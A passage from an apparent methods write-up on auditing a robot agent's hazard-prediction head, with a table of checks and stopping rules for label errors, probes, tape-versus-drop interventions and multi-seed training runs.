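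| Check | Work required | Stopping rule | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified audit | A few hours of labelling | If the miss rate in any lighting condition exceeds 20%, repair the labels before training | Strong for image datasets |
| Ranked search for errors | One classifier, then review in batches of 100 | Stop when a batch contains no more errors than a random batch from the same strata | Good for random errors, weaker for real ones |
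| Probes with a control task | Minutes, once one agent with the head and one without exist | If danger is unreadable where tape and danger disagree, return to the labels | Useful for diagnosis, but not a test of safety |
| Tape and drop interventions | Staged or simulated scenes at about 50 locations | If the tape effect exceeds a quarter of the drop effect, remove or detach the head and test again | Tests on concept-based networks, but a proposal for value estimates |
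| Four training runs | Up to 40 runs with ten seeds each | Keep the head only if the interval excludes an unacceptable loss | Separate parts tested, full design a proposal |

The interventions are still needed after the probe check passes, since a danger feature that the probe can read may go unused. For the last check, the designer can first train only two versions of the agent, one with no head and one with the full head, and add the other two if the full head does harm. The number of seeds should stay fixed, because adding seeds until the result looks favourable makes a chance gain more likely to pass the check.

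The figure of one quarter in the fourth rule has no experimental basis. A designer could calibrate it by training several agents on labels with known faults, measuring each agent's tape and drop effects, and recording how often it falls in a simulated building without tape.

If the hazard label depends on what the robot does next, its meaning changes with the policy, so the designer should repeat the audit and the interventions whenever the policy improves substantially.
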